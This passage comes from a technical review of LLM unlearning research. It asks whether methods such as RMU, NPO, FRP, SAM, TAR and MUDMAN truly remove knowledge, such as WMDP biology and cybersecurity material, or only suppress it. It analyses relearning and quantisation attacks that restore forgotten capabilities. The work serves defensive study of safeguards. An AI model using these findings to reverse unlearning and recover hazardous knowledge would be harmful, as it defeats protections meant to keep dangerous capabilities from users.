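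When the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 under RMU and a weighted form of GA, the most separated models had degraded about a quarter as much on the retain set as the ordinary model. Separation helped much less under a method that pushes the weights away from their starting values, where the advantage was about 1.3 times and the errors overlapped. Because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model, this is the cleanest evidence that overlap causes damage to other text. Wybitul and colleagues didn't run relearning attacks, so their results don't show whether the damage makes forgetting reversible.

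Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, compared image classifiers from before and after grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients fell from 0.990 to 0.521 in a small convolutional network and from 0.999 to 0.426 in a ResNet. They explain the drop by modelling the network as a set of modules. If each example activates a module with probability $p$, and gradients within a module have correlation $\rho$, the expected correlation between two examples is $p\rho$. With $\rho$ close to 1, the values after grokking suggest that each example uses about half the modules, though this estimate comes from the same measurements it is meant to explain.

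Under several unlearning methods, the grokked networks generally forgot more and kept more accuracy on the retain set. But the two checkpoints differ in fit as well as overlap. The grokked ResNet fitted the retain set perfectly, while the earlier one reached only 79% accuracy. A perfect fit makes the gradients small, which can change their directions for reasons unrelated to how the network organises knowledge.

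The evidence on language is weaker still. Phi-1.5 did not grok on TOFU, so Liang and Li compared examples it had learned by epoch 20 with examples on which its loss was still falling. Gradient ascent on 50 examples lowered a score for how much of the answers could still be extracted from 0.597 to 0.344 for the early group and to 0.518 for the other. Examples learned early may simply be easier, which could explain the gap. The results also include no relearning attack, so they bear on how easily the model forgets but don't show whether the forgetting lasts.

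### Depth or direction?

The output-layer account attributes suppression to the late feed-forward blocks, which fits the patching results for gradient difference and DPO. It also predicts that unlearning would last longer if training changed earlier layers, but RMU changes earlier layers and can still be reversed. The shared-direction account fits RMU because it predicts reversible changes at any depth, but it doesn't predict that GA and DPO would act late.

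Both accounts can be true of the same edit. If training moved a late block's keys against the average hidden state of the forget text, the block could stop retrieving many facts at once. This change would be small and along the most common direction. Under both accounts, the facts would remain in the weights.

Sondej and Yang's search for the best layers partly separates them. They applied Circuit Breakers and MLP Breaking to different ranges of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, without retain training and with a damage limit of 0.5%. The table shows accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after the attack.

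| Layers | Circuit Breakers | Circuit Breakers with CIR | MLP Breaking with CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2 | 51.0 | 47.4 |
| 6–12 | 57.2 | 43.7 | 37.4 |
| 12–18 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 44.5 |
| 18–24 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| 24–30 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 41.0 |

Changing the depth of the Circuit Breakers loss made almost no difference, while projection helped at every depth. Layers 24 to 30 gave the second-best result with MLP Breaking, so a late change can last if it avoids the common directions. This favours the shared-direction account. Depth still matters with projection, because layers 6 to 12 were clearly best. However, both losses act on internal activations, and the output-layer account mainly concerns losses such as GA.

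*RepSelect* uses GA's gradient and made the forgetting durable by changing only the directions of the update. But shrinking the main components may also have moved the change to other layers. Patching a RepSelect model would show whether its effect still arises in the last few blocks.

A full test would use one output-based loss, such as NPO, and vary depth and direction separately. Each run would train either the last few feed-forward blocks or only the earlier ones, with or without projection. All runs would stop at the same KL divergence on ordinary text. The relearning attack would again need held-out facts and a comparison model that never learned them. If depth is the cause, training the earlier blocks should make forgetting last even without projection, and a projected change to the last blocks should still be easy to reverse. If shared directions are the cause, projection should help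 forgetting last at either depth, and depth should matter little.

A test that needs no new unlearning runs would use the weight change of an ordinary GA model. In each layer, one can split the change into a part that acts on the 50 most common input directions and a part that acts on the rest, then undo one part at a time. If the shared-direction account is right, undoing the common part should bring most answers back, wherever in the network that part lies. If the output-layer account is right, undoing the whole change in the last few blocks should be enough to bring them back, and undoing the common part elsewhere should do little.

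## Does moving further from the original weights make forgetting last?

If unlearning tends to stop at a solution that suppresses knowledge and lies close to the original weights, moving the weights further away might make forgetting last. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted* on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain without the forget set for comparison.

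### Forgotten pictures return without an attacker showing them

The experiment trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then made it unlearn 500 pictures, either all airplanes or taken from every class. The pictures were atypical, because a network can recognise a typical airplane it has never seen, so its accuracy on typical pictures can't show whether unlearning worked. A network retrained without the atypical airplanes gets fewer than half of them right.

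Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on these airplanes down to about 50%. Ten passes of fine-tuning on the retain set then raised it to nearly 100%, although the fine-tuning included none of the forgotten pictures. Circuit Breakers, training on random labels and SCRUB (which drives the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original's) were all this easy to reverse. The same fine-tuning did not change the retrained network's accuracy. Fine-tuning on test pictures, which the network had never trained on, restored somewhat less accuracy.

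Siddiqui and colleagues then looked for properties of the weights that predicted which unlearning methods would be hard to reverse. One was how far the method had moved the weights from their original values. Methods that moved them further were generally harder to reverse, and the easiest to reverse had moved them least.

The other predictor was linear mode connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, and a rise in loss along that line is called a barrier. The retrained network had a barrier between it and the original, even though both started from the same initial weights. SCRUB's network had no barrier, but the networks from methods with some resistance did. The evidence for both predictors is a comparison of plots for about a dozen methods.

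### Three methods that push the weights away

Siddiqui and colleagues turned these observations into three unlearning methods.

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights by about 66.
- Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
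- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) keeps the retain loss low for the current network but raises the loss at the midpoint between it and the original, which builds a barrier.

The table compares Weight Distortion to ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay. The attack used only retain data, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Forget accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy after attack | Test accuracy after attack |
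|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 10 passes | 94.5 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
| Weight decay, 100 passes | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion, 1 pass | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion, 100 passes | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

Weight Distortion resisted well after a single pass, but its forget accuracy still ended above the retrained network's, so some of the information probably remained. It also lowered test accuracy by about four points. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off across methods, with the most resistant networks scoring lowest on the test set.

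Weight Dist Reg resisted well on the ResNet-18 but failed on a ResNet-34 with the same settings. The paper attributes the failure to those settings. On Imagenette, a set of larger pictures, Weight Dist Reg's forget accuracy fell from 84% to 74% during the attack. But the retrained network scored 68% before the attack, so Weight Dist Reg had not forgotten much by then. CBFT produced a larger barrier than the other methods but a fairly small distance, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted less than the other two. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance is the more reliable predictor.

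Two of the three methods never use the forget set. They disturb the network or push it away from its original weights, then train it on the remaining data (the retain set). The forgotten pictures fade because nothing reinforces them. This is close to retraining from damaged weights, so the distance from the original weights may only reflect how much retraining took place, and the retraining may be what makes the forgetting last. For knowledge a language model picked up in pretraining, the equivalent retain set would be the rest of the pretraining corpus.

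Another difference is that rounding the classifiers' weights did not bring back the forgotten pictures, whereas rounding often restored forgotten text in the quantisation experiments on language models.

### Language models that moved far and relearned anyway

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested whether distance from the original weights predicts lasting forgetting, using TOFU and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They measured forgetting by extraction strength. The evaluation finds the shortest opening of an answer from which the model can complete the rest correctly. Extraction strength is the share of the answer that the model then supplies, so 0 means that it can't complete the answer.

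The table gives averages over three forget-set sizes for the 1B model. The attack was one pass of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together. Selective pruning deletes neurons that are much more active on forget text than on retain text. Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) is Chen and colleagues' own method, and its parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly it protects retain text.

| Method | Weight distance | Utility before attack | Rise in extraction strength |
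|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.007 |
| GA | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.315 |
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.318 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.205 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.637 |
| Selective pruning | 121 | 0.49 | 0.113 |
| FRP ($\beta=0$) | 112 | 0.38 | 0.049 |
| FRP ($\beta=0.15$) | 81 | 0.49 | 0.102 |

Distance from the original weights does not by itself explain which models relearned less. The pruned models in the table moved about a hundred times as far as the others and relearned less, but models relearned more after selective pruning than after FRP, even though selective pruning moved the weights further. When Chen and colleagues matched the two methods at a distance of about 87, extraction strength rose by 0.173 after selective pruning and by 0.079 after FRP.

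The retrained models are a stronger counterexample. TOFU's reference models, made by fine-tuning the same base model on only the remaining biographies, relearned the least, yet on average they lie only 3.0 from the model that learned all the biographies. Weights without the knowledge therefore exist at three to five times the distance that GA, gradient difference, NPO and RMU moved, and at a small fraction of the distance that pruning moved. The distance of 3.0 is only an upper limit on how far the weights must move to remove the knowledge in this setting, and removing facts learned in pretraining could require much more.

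A model can also move far without forgetting anything. Chen and colleagues added random noise to every feed-forward weight of Qwen2.5-14B, which moved the weights a distance of 404, close to FRP's 443. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions barely changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%, and fine-tuning didn't raise it because there was no forgetting to undo. This shows that distance alone can't be used to score unlearning, but it isn't evidence against the narrower claim that distance helps forgetting last once it has happened.

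In these models, linear mode connectivity couldn't distinguish RMU, which relearned the most, from FRP, which relearned the least. The loss showed no barrier along the line from the original 1B model to any of 42 models that FRP, gradient difference, NPO or RMU produced. Only selective pruning gave barriers.

### The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap

Chen and colleagues argue that whether forgetting lasts depends on which weights move. The gradient of a weight $W_{ij}$ has the activation of its input channel $j$ as a factor. If that channel is inactive on all retain text, the weight's gradient is zero during fine-tuning on that text, so an edit to the weight survives.

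Suppose one output reads two channels with weights $(4,3)$. Forget text activates both channels by 1, so the output is 7. Retain text activates only the first, so the output is 4. The smallest weight change that brings the forget output to zero lowers both weights by 3.5, to $(0.5,-0.5)$. Fine-tuning on retain text then restores the first weight to 4, and the forget output rises to 3.5, half its original value. This is one way retain data alone could revive forgotten material.

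If unlearning instead changes only the second weight, from 3 to −4, the forget output is also zero and retain-only fine-tuning leaves it there. This edit is more durable and also moves the weights further, by 7 instead of 4.9. But it lasts because the channel is inactive on retain text, and it would last whether it had removed the knowledge or only cancelled it. An attacker with forget text can reactivate the channel and reverse the edit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their argument covers only small steps.

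Real channels are rarely silent, so the score uses ratios. Let $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ be the size of channel $j$'s activations in the original model on samples of forget and retain text, and let $\epsilon$ be a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The importance of a weight for each kind of text is

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j+\epsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j+\epsilon}$$

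The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) compares these with the squared weight change $(\Delta W)^2$ over all attention and feed-forward matrices:

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos\left(F,(\Delta W)^2\right)-\cos\left(R,(\Delta W)^2\right)$$

A high FRAG score means that the update falls on weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text. Random noise scores low because it changes both kinds of weights equally. Computing FRAG takes 25 seconds on the 1B model, compared with about 30 minutes for the shortest relearning attack.

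### How well does the score predict relearning?

Chen and colleagues compared FRAG and distance across 30 models, covering five methods, three forget-set sizes and two model sizes. They left out collapsed models. The rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. A more negative value means a better predictor of resistance. The six FRP models could favour FRAG because both are built on the same principle. Without those models, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. Among the remaining 3B models, the correlation for distance was +0.13, so those that had moved further tended to relearn slightly more.

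The paper also lists the distance, score and attack result for each of the 24 models without FRP, so the reported correlations can be checked. The correlation for distance is −0.10, as reported. The correlation for the listed FRAG scores is about −0.30, and rounding could bring it to −0.38 at most. This may be because Chen and colleagues calculated the reported correlation with a different version of the score. A table comparing importance measures describes FRAG's as weight size times forget activation, without the division by retain activation. The listed data support the finding that distance predicts poorly, but the evidence that FRAG predicts well is weaker than the reported correlation suggests.

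FRAG also barely distinguishes the most common methods. GA, gradient difference, NPO and RMU all scored below 0.0002 on TOFU, while selective pruning scored 0.002 to 0.016 and FRP higher still. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates selective edits from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones. It is not much help in choosing between NPO and RMU, even though relearning was far greater after RMU.

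### What Forget-Retain Pruning costs

FRP builds the same principle into an unlearning method. For each row of a feed-forward matrix, it ranks the weights by $F$, by $R$ and by size, and combines the ranks into one score:

$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{rank}(F_{ij})-\beta\,\mathrm{rank}(R_{ij})+\lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

It then sets the highest-scoring weights in the row to zero, usually the top 3%. The size term, scaled by $\lambda$, ensures that the deleted weights are large enough for the edit to have an effect.

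On the 1B model, FRP relearned half as much as NPO at about the same utility. FRP resisted relearning most at a lower utility of 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the retrained model. On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP cut cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retain data left it at 41.7%. Accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

A longer attack also shows that FRP doesn't remove the knowledge. After unlearning 10% of the authors, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 1B models on the forget and retain sets for up to ten passes.

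| Model | Before attack | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
| FRP | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.936 | 0.999 |

FRP and the retrained model start at almost the same extraction strength, but FRP relearns much faster. After ten passes, its extraction strength is closer to NPO's than to the retrained model's, although its weights had moved about a hundred times as far as NPO's.

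The zero-gradient argument should apply best when the attacker has only retain data. But under that attack, extraction strength in the 3B model rose about as much after NPO (0.026) as after FRP with $\beta=0$ (0.028). NPO also kept more utility, 0.66 versus 0.50 for FRP, and had moved the weights by only 1.5. So neither a large distance nor a high FRAG is necessary to resist retain-only fine-tuning.

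### Weights can move far without changing the model

Distance can't be the cause of resistance to relearning, because many changes to the weights leave a network's function unchanged. For example, shuffling the feed-forward neurons within each layer of Llama 2 7B, while keeping each neuron's weights together, doesn't change any output. If a typical weight is 0.01, the shuffle moves the weights by about 930, far more than any unlearning method above. The shuffled model also relearns exactly as fast as before, because gradient descent and Adam make the same updates to each neuron wherever it sits in the layer.

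Rescaling a neuron can slow relearning without removing any knowledge. Take the earlier example of a neuron whose coefficient unlearning has lowered to 0.5 and whose value vector adds 2 to the answer's logit per unit. If its activation function is ReLU, we can multiply the key by 5 and divide the value vector by 5. The neuron still adds 1 to the logit, but the squared slope of the logit falls from about 10,000 to about 406, so a plain gradient step recovers the answer about 25 times more slowly at first. An attacker can restore the original speed by reversing the rescaling.

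ResNets allow a similar change. They normalise after each convolution, so halving a convolution's weights doesn't change the network's output once the normalisation statistics have adjusted. Part of the distance that weight decay produced in Siddiqui and colleagues' networks may have come from this kind of rescaling.

*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses these symmetries to protect privacy. An attacker who holds both the original and the unlearned model can subtract one from the other, and the difference approximates the gradient of the forgotten example. WARP hides this signal by moving the weights in ways that barely affect predictions on the retain set, while shrinking the gradients of the forget examples. With one gradient-ascent method for image classifiers, the attacker's hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 3.0% to 1.4%, and test accuracy fell by about one point.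 Maheri and colleagues didn't run relearning attacks, so their results show that added distance can hide what a model has unlearned, but not whether it makes forgetting last.

### Mixing in fresh random weights

If distance helped because it undid earlier training, one could try to return the weights to their untrained state a little at a time. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, do this with the update

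$$\theta_t=\alpha\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{init}}-\eta\,\nabla_r+c\,\eta\,\nabla_f$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$ is a fresh random draw at every step, $\nabla_r$ and $\nabla_f$ are the gradients of the prediction loss on the retain and forget sets, $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ sets the strength of the gradient ascent.

The mixing acts mainly as strong weight decay with a little noise, although Tran and Woo argue that enough of it turns the weights back into a random initialisation. Independent draws largely cancel out, so with $\alpha=0.999$ the noise settles at about 2% of the spread of a fresh initialisation. The original weights shrink to 37% of their size after 1,000 steps if nothing else changes them. The mixing is therefore much like the weight-decay fine-tuning that Siddiqui and colleagues tested.

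They measure resistance by relearning convergence delay, which sums how far the model's error on the forget set is above its final level at each step of a relearning run. A longer delay is meant to show that less of the knowledge remains. But a model that starts with a very high error also scores well, even if it then recovers quickly. Their theory assumes a convex loss and gives only an upper bound on the delay, so raising the bound doesn't guarantee a longer delay.

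The method worked fairly well on image classifiers. When 30% of the Tiny ImageNet training pictures had to be forgotten, a ResNet-50 with noise mixing scored 50.8% on those pictures, compared with 47.0% for a retrained network and 60.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. It also had a high relearning delay.

The result reversed in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Tran and Woo made unlearn nudity. Adding the noise to an existing method called ESD cut the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but it also shortened the relearning delay under Adam from 538 to 524. Adding gradient ascent as well shortened the delay to 517. Adding the noise to SalUn also shortened the delay. The delays fell by only about 5% at most, but the method was designed to lengthen them. Tran and Woo suspect that Adam's dynamics are responsible. Neither experiment involved a language model.

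### What a short distance implies

A small weight distance is a reason for concern that forgetting won't last, but a large one is little evidence either way. Khan and Sohel's bound implies that suppressing an answer over a short distance tends to leave a steep slope in its log-probability, which speeds up relearning. For example, if unlearning lowers the answer's log-probability by 7 and moves the weights by 0.75, about as far as NPO moved them on the 1B model, the average slope along the straight line back to the original weights is 9.3.

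If the weights have moved by 112, the average slope along the line back is only 0.06. But the attacker can use any weights that produce the answer, and some may be much closer than the original weights.

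## Which changes to the optimisation lead away from suppression?

Researchers have tried to make forgetting last by seeking flatter regions of the loss, using a different optimiser, simulating relearning attacks during training, blocking the gradients that relearning needs, and choosing which weights to train. Most of these changes aim to slow relearning. A model can be slow to relearn a fact that its weights still hold, so resistance to a relearning attack isn't enough to show that the fact was removed.

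### Training towards a flat region

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as an opponent who can move the unlearned weights a distance of at most $\rho$ in any direction. Training minimises the forget loss after the opponent's best move:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

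Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss and $\delta$ is the opponent's change to the weights. If $\rho$ is small, the forget loss is nearly linear in $\delta$, so the opponent's best $\delta$ points along the gradient of the forget loss. One training step then has four parts.

1. Compute the forget gradient on a batch of text and set $\delta=\rho\,\nabla\ell_f(\theta)/\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$.
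2. Compute the forget gradient again at the shifted weights, $g_f=\nabla\ell_f(\theta+\delta)$.
3. Compute the retain gradient $g_r$ at the unshifted weights.
4. Update the unshifted weights to $\theta-\eta\,(g_f+\lambda g_r)$.

This procedure is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers developed to help networks generalise. Its link to curvature comes from substituting $\delta$ into the loss:

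$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$$

SAM lowers both the forget loss and its slope. The derivative of the slope term is $\rho Hv$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $v$ is the unit vector along the gradient, so SAM favours weights around which the slope changes little.

With GA, this slope is the slope of the forget text's log-probability, which determines how fast relearning starts. With NPO, the two slopes match less closely because NPO's gradient shrinks as the text becomes unlikely, so its loss can be flat where the log-probability is still steep.

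Fan and colleagues made Zephyr unlearn WMDP's biology material and then fine-tuned it on small samples of the forget text. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where chance is 25%, and on MMLU.

| Method | Before attack | After 20 texts, 1 pass | After 20 texts, 3 passes | After 60 texts, 1 pass | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 42 |
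| Gradient difference | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 | 43 |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28 | 35 | 47 | 56 | 46 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 | 57 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 57 |

SAM slowed relearning, but its advantage shrank when the attacker had more text. After 20 texts, the NPO model had regained 4 points with SAM and 17 without it. After 60 texts, it had regained 29 points with SAM and 37 without it. On the Harry Potter books from MUSE, both versions had a verbatim score of zero before the attack, which raised it to 58.4 with SAM and 67.5 without it. A model retrained without the books scores about 14.

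RMU benefited least from flattening the loss. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7, while the attack can change every layer. Robustness improved when they shifted more layers during training. Another possible reason is that RMU's loss is computed on hidden states, so flattening it does not directly flatten the prediction loss that the attacker minimises.

The opponent in the formula is also far weaker than a real attacker. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01, while a single Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves a model with 7 billion weights by about 0.84. Such an attack leaves the protected region at its first step, so SAM can help only if the flat region extends much further than training required. Enlarging the region to $\rho=0.1$ lowered the score on retained knowledge for the books from 35.5 to 23.9.

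The slope may not be the whole explanation either. Fan and colleagues added the term $\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$ to NPO, which to first order gives the same loss as SAM's. After three passes over 20 texts, that model's accuracy was 57%, much closer to plain NPO's 63% than to SAM's 41%. Averaging the loss over random shifts of the weights gave 58%.

SAM also showed no advantage in a later comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, attacked Zephyr with documents that the defender had not used. After 125 steps, accuracy on the biology questions was 36.4% for NPO and 38.5% for NPO with SAM. On cybersecurity it was 31.1% and 35.6%. Unlike Fan and colleagues, they had adjusted every model to keep at least 95% of its original general performance, which may have removed some of SAM's effect.

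### Optimisers that use less information

One might expect an optimiser with more information about the loss to unlearn more thoroughly. Second-order unlearning (SOUL), which Jia, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, follows this idea. It builds on influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights would differ if one of its $n$ training examples had been missing. Near a minimum of the training loss, the estimate is

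$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of that example's loss and $H$ here holds the second derivatives of the training loss. SOUL approximates this removal with many small steps of Sophia, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by an estimate of curvature. Dividing by the curvature lengthens the step in flat directions, where Xiao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reverses changes slowly.

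Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, found the opposite pattern when they rounded unlearned models to 4 bits. They unlearned the MUSE data with NPO and compared Sophia, Adam and versions of Adam that compress the update to 8 bits or 1 bit. Forgetting was similar before rounding, but afterwards the models unlearned with Sophia recovered the most forgotten knowledge, and those unlearned with 1-bit Adam were among those that recovered the least. Rounding is a different test from relearning, so this doesn't show that Sophia's forgetting is easier to reverse by fine-tuning.

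Their explanation for the compressed optimisers is that compression maps slightly perturbed weights onto the same discrete values, so the result tolerates noise. But these optimisers compress only the update, and the weights stay at full precision. A simpler possibility is that an update that keeps only signs moves every weight by the full learning rate at every step, which pushes more weights across a rounding boundary.

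Sign updates also keep an NPO run from stalling early as its gradient shrinks. In the earlier model with a suppressing weight and a memory weight, plain gradient descent on NPO needs about 2.5 trillion steps to bring the memory weight to zero. A sign update with the same learning rate of 0.01 lowers both weights by 0.01 per step, however small the gradient is. The answer's probability reaches 0.01 after 190 steps, and the memory weight reaches zero after 300.

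Sign-based optimisers keep the update size constant, but with a retain loss the sign depends on the sum of the forget and retain gradients, and the retain gradient dominates as the forget gradient fades. In Lang and colleagues' relearning tests, sign-based optimisers beat Adam only occasionally, so a constant update size isn't enough by itself to avoid suppression.

The clearest gains came from zeroth-order optimisation, which never computes a gradient by backpropagation. It shifts all the weights slightly along random directions $u_i$ and measures how the loss $f$ changes:

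$$\widehat{\nabla}f(\theta)=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i)-f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the shift and $q$ the number of directions. On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, up to a scale factor. The smoothed loss is the mean of $f$ over random shifts of size $\mu$. SAM minimises the worst loss near the current weights, while this method minimises the average loss there.

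On the MUSE books, zeroth-order unlearning forgot less than Adam before any attack and damaged retained knowledge more. But after 100 steps of relearning, it had the lowest forget scores of all the optimisers, with both gradient difference and NPO. Lang and colleagues then alternated 20 Adam steps with 20 zeroth-order steps, ending with zeroth-order steps. This hybrid forgot as well as Adam and resisted relearning better than SAM. Their plots show the order of the methods clearly but give no exact scores.

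The zeroth-order method seems to reach a separate basin of the loss. Unlearning scores changed along the straight line between its weights and Adam's, but stayed stable along the line between Adam's weights and those of the sign-based models. Mode connectivity is weak evidence of durability, though, because it did not distinguish RMU from pruned models in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Randomness may explain more of the effect. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.00001 to the true gradient, so a step estimated from only a few random directions is almost entirely random movement. This is similar to adding noise to the weights, which made forgetting last in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers but somewhat reduced their accuracy.

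The runs differed in length and learning rate as well as optimiser. On WMDP, the zeroth-order and hybrid runs took up to 400 steps, compared with 150 for the others. With NPO, the learning rates for the zeroth-order and hybrid runs were tuned between 0.00001 and 0.00005, while Adam's stayed between 0.000005 and 0.00001. Longer runs and higher learning rates can themselves make forgetting last, so these experiments don't isolate the optimiser's effect.

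The optimiser's effect on general ability depended on the unlearning method. Lang and colleagues averaged scores on three tests of common sense, truthfulness and science, and the original Zephyr scored 53.3. After unlearning with RMU, the average was 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with the zeroth-order optimiser. After NPO, it was 33.1 with Adam and 41.1 with the zeroth-order optimiser.

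### Simulating the attack during training

SAM simulates an attack of one very short step. Tamper-resistant training (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published in 2024, simulates a longer one. TAR copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on forget text and computes the unlearning gradient on the copy. It then applies that gradient to the main model, so that the main model learns to resist such fine-tuning.

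Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* that this might help because ordinary unlearning leaves the harmful parts of the network dormant, and backpropagation can't find dormant weights. Fine-tuning the copy reactivates them, so the gradient can reach and change them.

In the single-neuron example, unlearning lowered the coefficient from 4 to 0.5, and the value vector's gradient shrank with it. If fine-tuning the copy raises the coefficient back to 4, that gradient becomes eight times as large, but the key's gradient is still 25 times larger than the value vector's. Simulating the attack therefore lets training continue, but most of the change still falls on the key, which controls retrieval.

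MUDMAN adds two elements to this procedure. The first is Disruption Masking, which applies the unlearning gradient only to weights where it has the same sign as the retain gradient. Suppose the unlearning gradient for three weights is $(3,-2,1)$ and the retain gradient is $(-2,-1,1)$. A full step against the unlearning gradient raises the retain loss at a rate of 3. Masking leaves $(0,-2,1)$, which lowers the retain loss at a rate of 3 and still lowers the forget loss at a rate of 5, compared with 14 for the full step. The mask prevents, at least to first order, damage that an ordinary retain loss repairs only after it has happened.

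MUDMAN also divides the unlearning gradient by its norm, because Sondej and colleagues saw the gradient shrink late in training. In a 14-million-parameter model that had to forget how to write Python, the forget loss after 300 relearning passes was 4.80 without the rescaling and 8.51 with it. This suggests that removal stalls partly because the gradient shrinks, though the model is tiny and the run also used masking and a simulated attacker.

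In tests on three models of up to 1 billion parameters, Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%, and that masking accounted for most of the difference. They used TAR's simulated attack without its initial step, which scrambles the model's representations of harmful text, so the comparison is weak evidence about the full method. In the WMDP experiment, they rejected any run that lost more than one percentage point on MMLU, a limit that Fan and colleagues' NPO models would have missed by a wide margin.

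MUDMAN's resistance probably comes from switching neurons off. In each feed-forward block, it trains only the first matrix, which holds the keys, or the gating matrix in models that have one. Sondej and colleagues found these matrices the most effective to train. They suggest this is because only these matrices can deactivate a neuron, after which backpropagation can't update the weights on either side of it. The value vectors never change, and the mechanism would work just as well if the knowledge remained, though this doesn't prove that it does.

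Sondej and colleagues also tried directly to favour erasing knowledge over hiding it. In one trial they allowed only updates that shrink a weight, and in another only updates that shrink the activations a weight produces. They rejected both methods. They point out that a freshly initialised network has many non-zero weights but no knowledge, so shrinking a weight doesn't necessarily erase anything. They tested most of these ideas one at a time on the 14-million-parameter model, without a simulated attack, and some might work in combination.

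GA can make an answer unlikely by raising the logits of wrong tokens. To avoid this, a third trial lowered the correct token's logit relative to the average of all logits. This sometimes worked better than the usual loss but was unreliable across datasets.

In another trial, they computed the forget gradient once, on the original model, and kept applying it. At the start of unlearning, this worked about as well as simulating an attacker, because the knowledge is still active in the original model and the gradient computed there points at the weights that produce the answer. Later in the run, the stored gradient was out of date and the advantage disappeared. RepSelect's single large step may also benefit from the knowledge still being active in the original model.

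### Sealing the gradient

Li and colleagues try to block relearning by reducing the gradient that it needs. Let $S$ be a smooth measure of the forbidden ability and $g_a$ the gradient of the attacker's loss at the released weights. If only some directions in weight space affect $S$, and $\Pi$ projects onto them, one attack step of size $\eta$ raises the score by

$$\Delta S\le\eta\,L\,\lVert\Pi g_a\rVert+O(\eta^2)$$

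where $L$ limits how fast $S$ can change. A forget loss makes $S$ small but doesn't control $\lVert\Pi g_a\rVert$. The bound only caps the gain from one step. A large projected gradient permits fast relearning without guaranteeing it, and a small one can grow as the attack continues.

They illustrate the gap with ReLU models that produce identical outputs on forbidden and retained text but have different gradients and gain different amounts from one attack step. This can happen with a single neuron whose output is $v\max(0,u)$, where $u$ is the input to the activation function and $v$ is the neuron's effect on the answer's logit.

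- With $u=2$ and $v=0$, the output is zero, but the gradient for $v$ is not, so fine-tuning can teach the neuron the answer again.
- With $u=-3$ and $v=2$, the output is also zero, and so is the gradient for both weights. Fine-tuning can't revive the neuron through this text.

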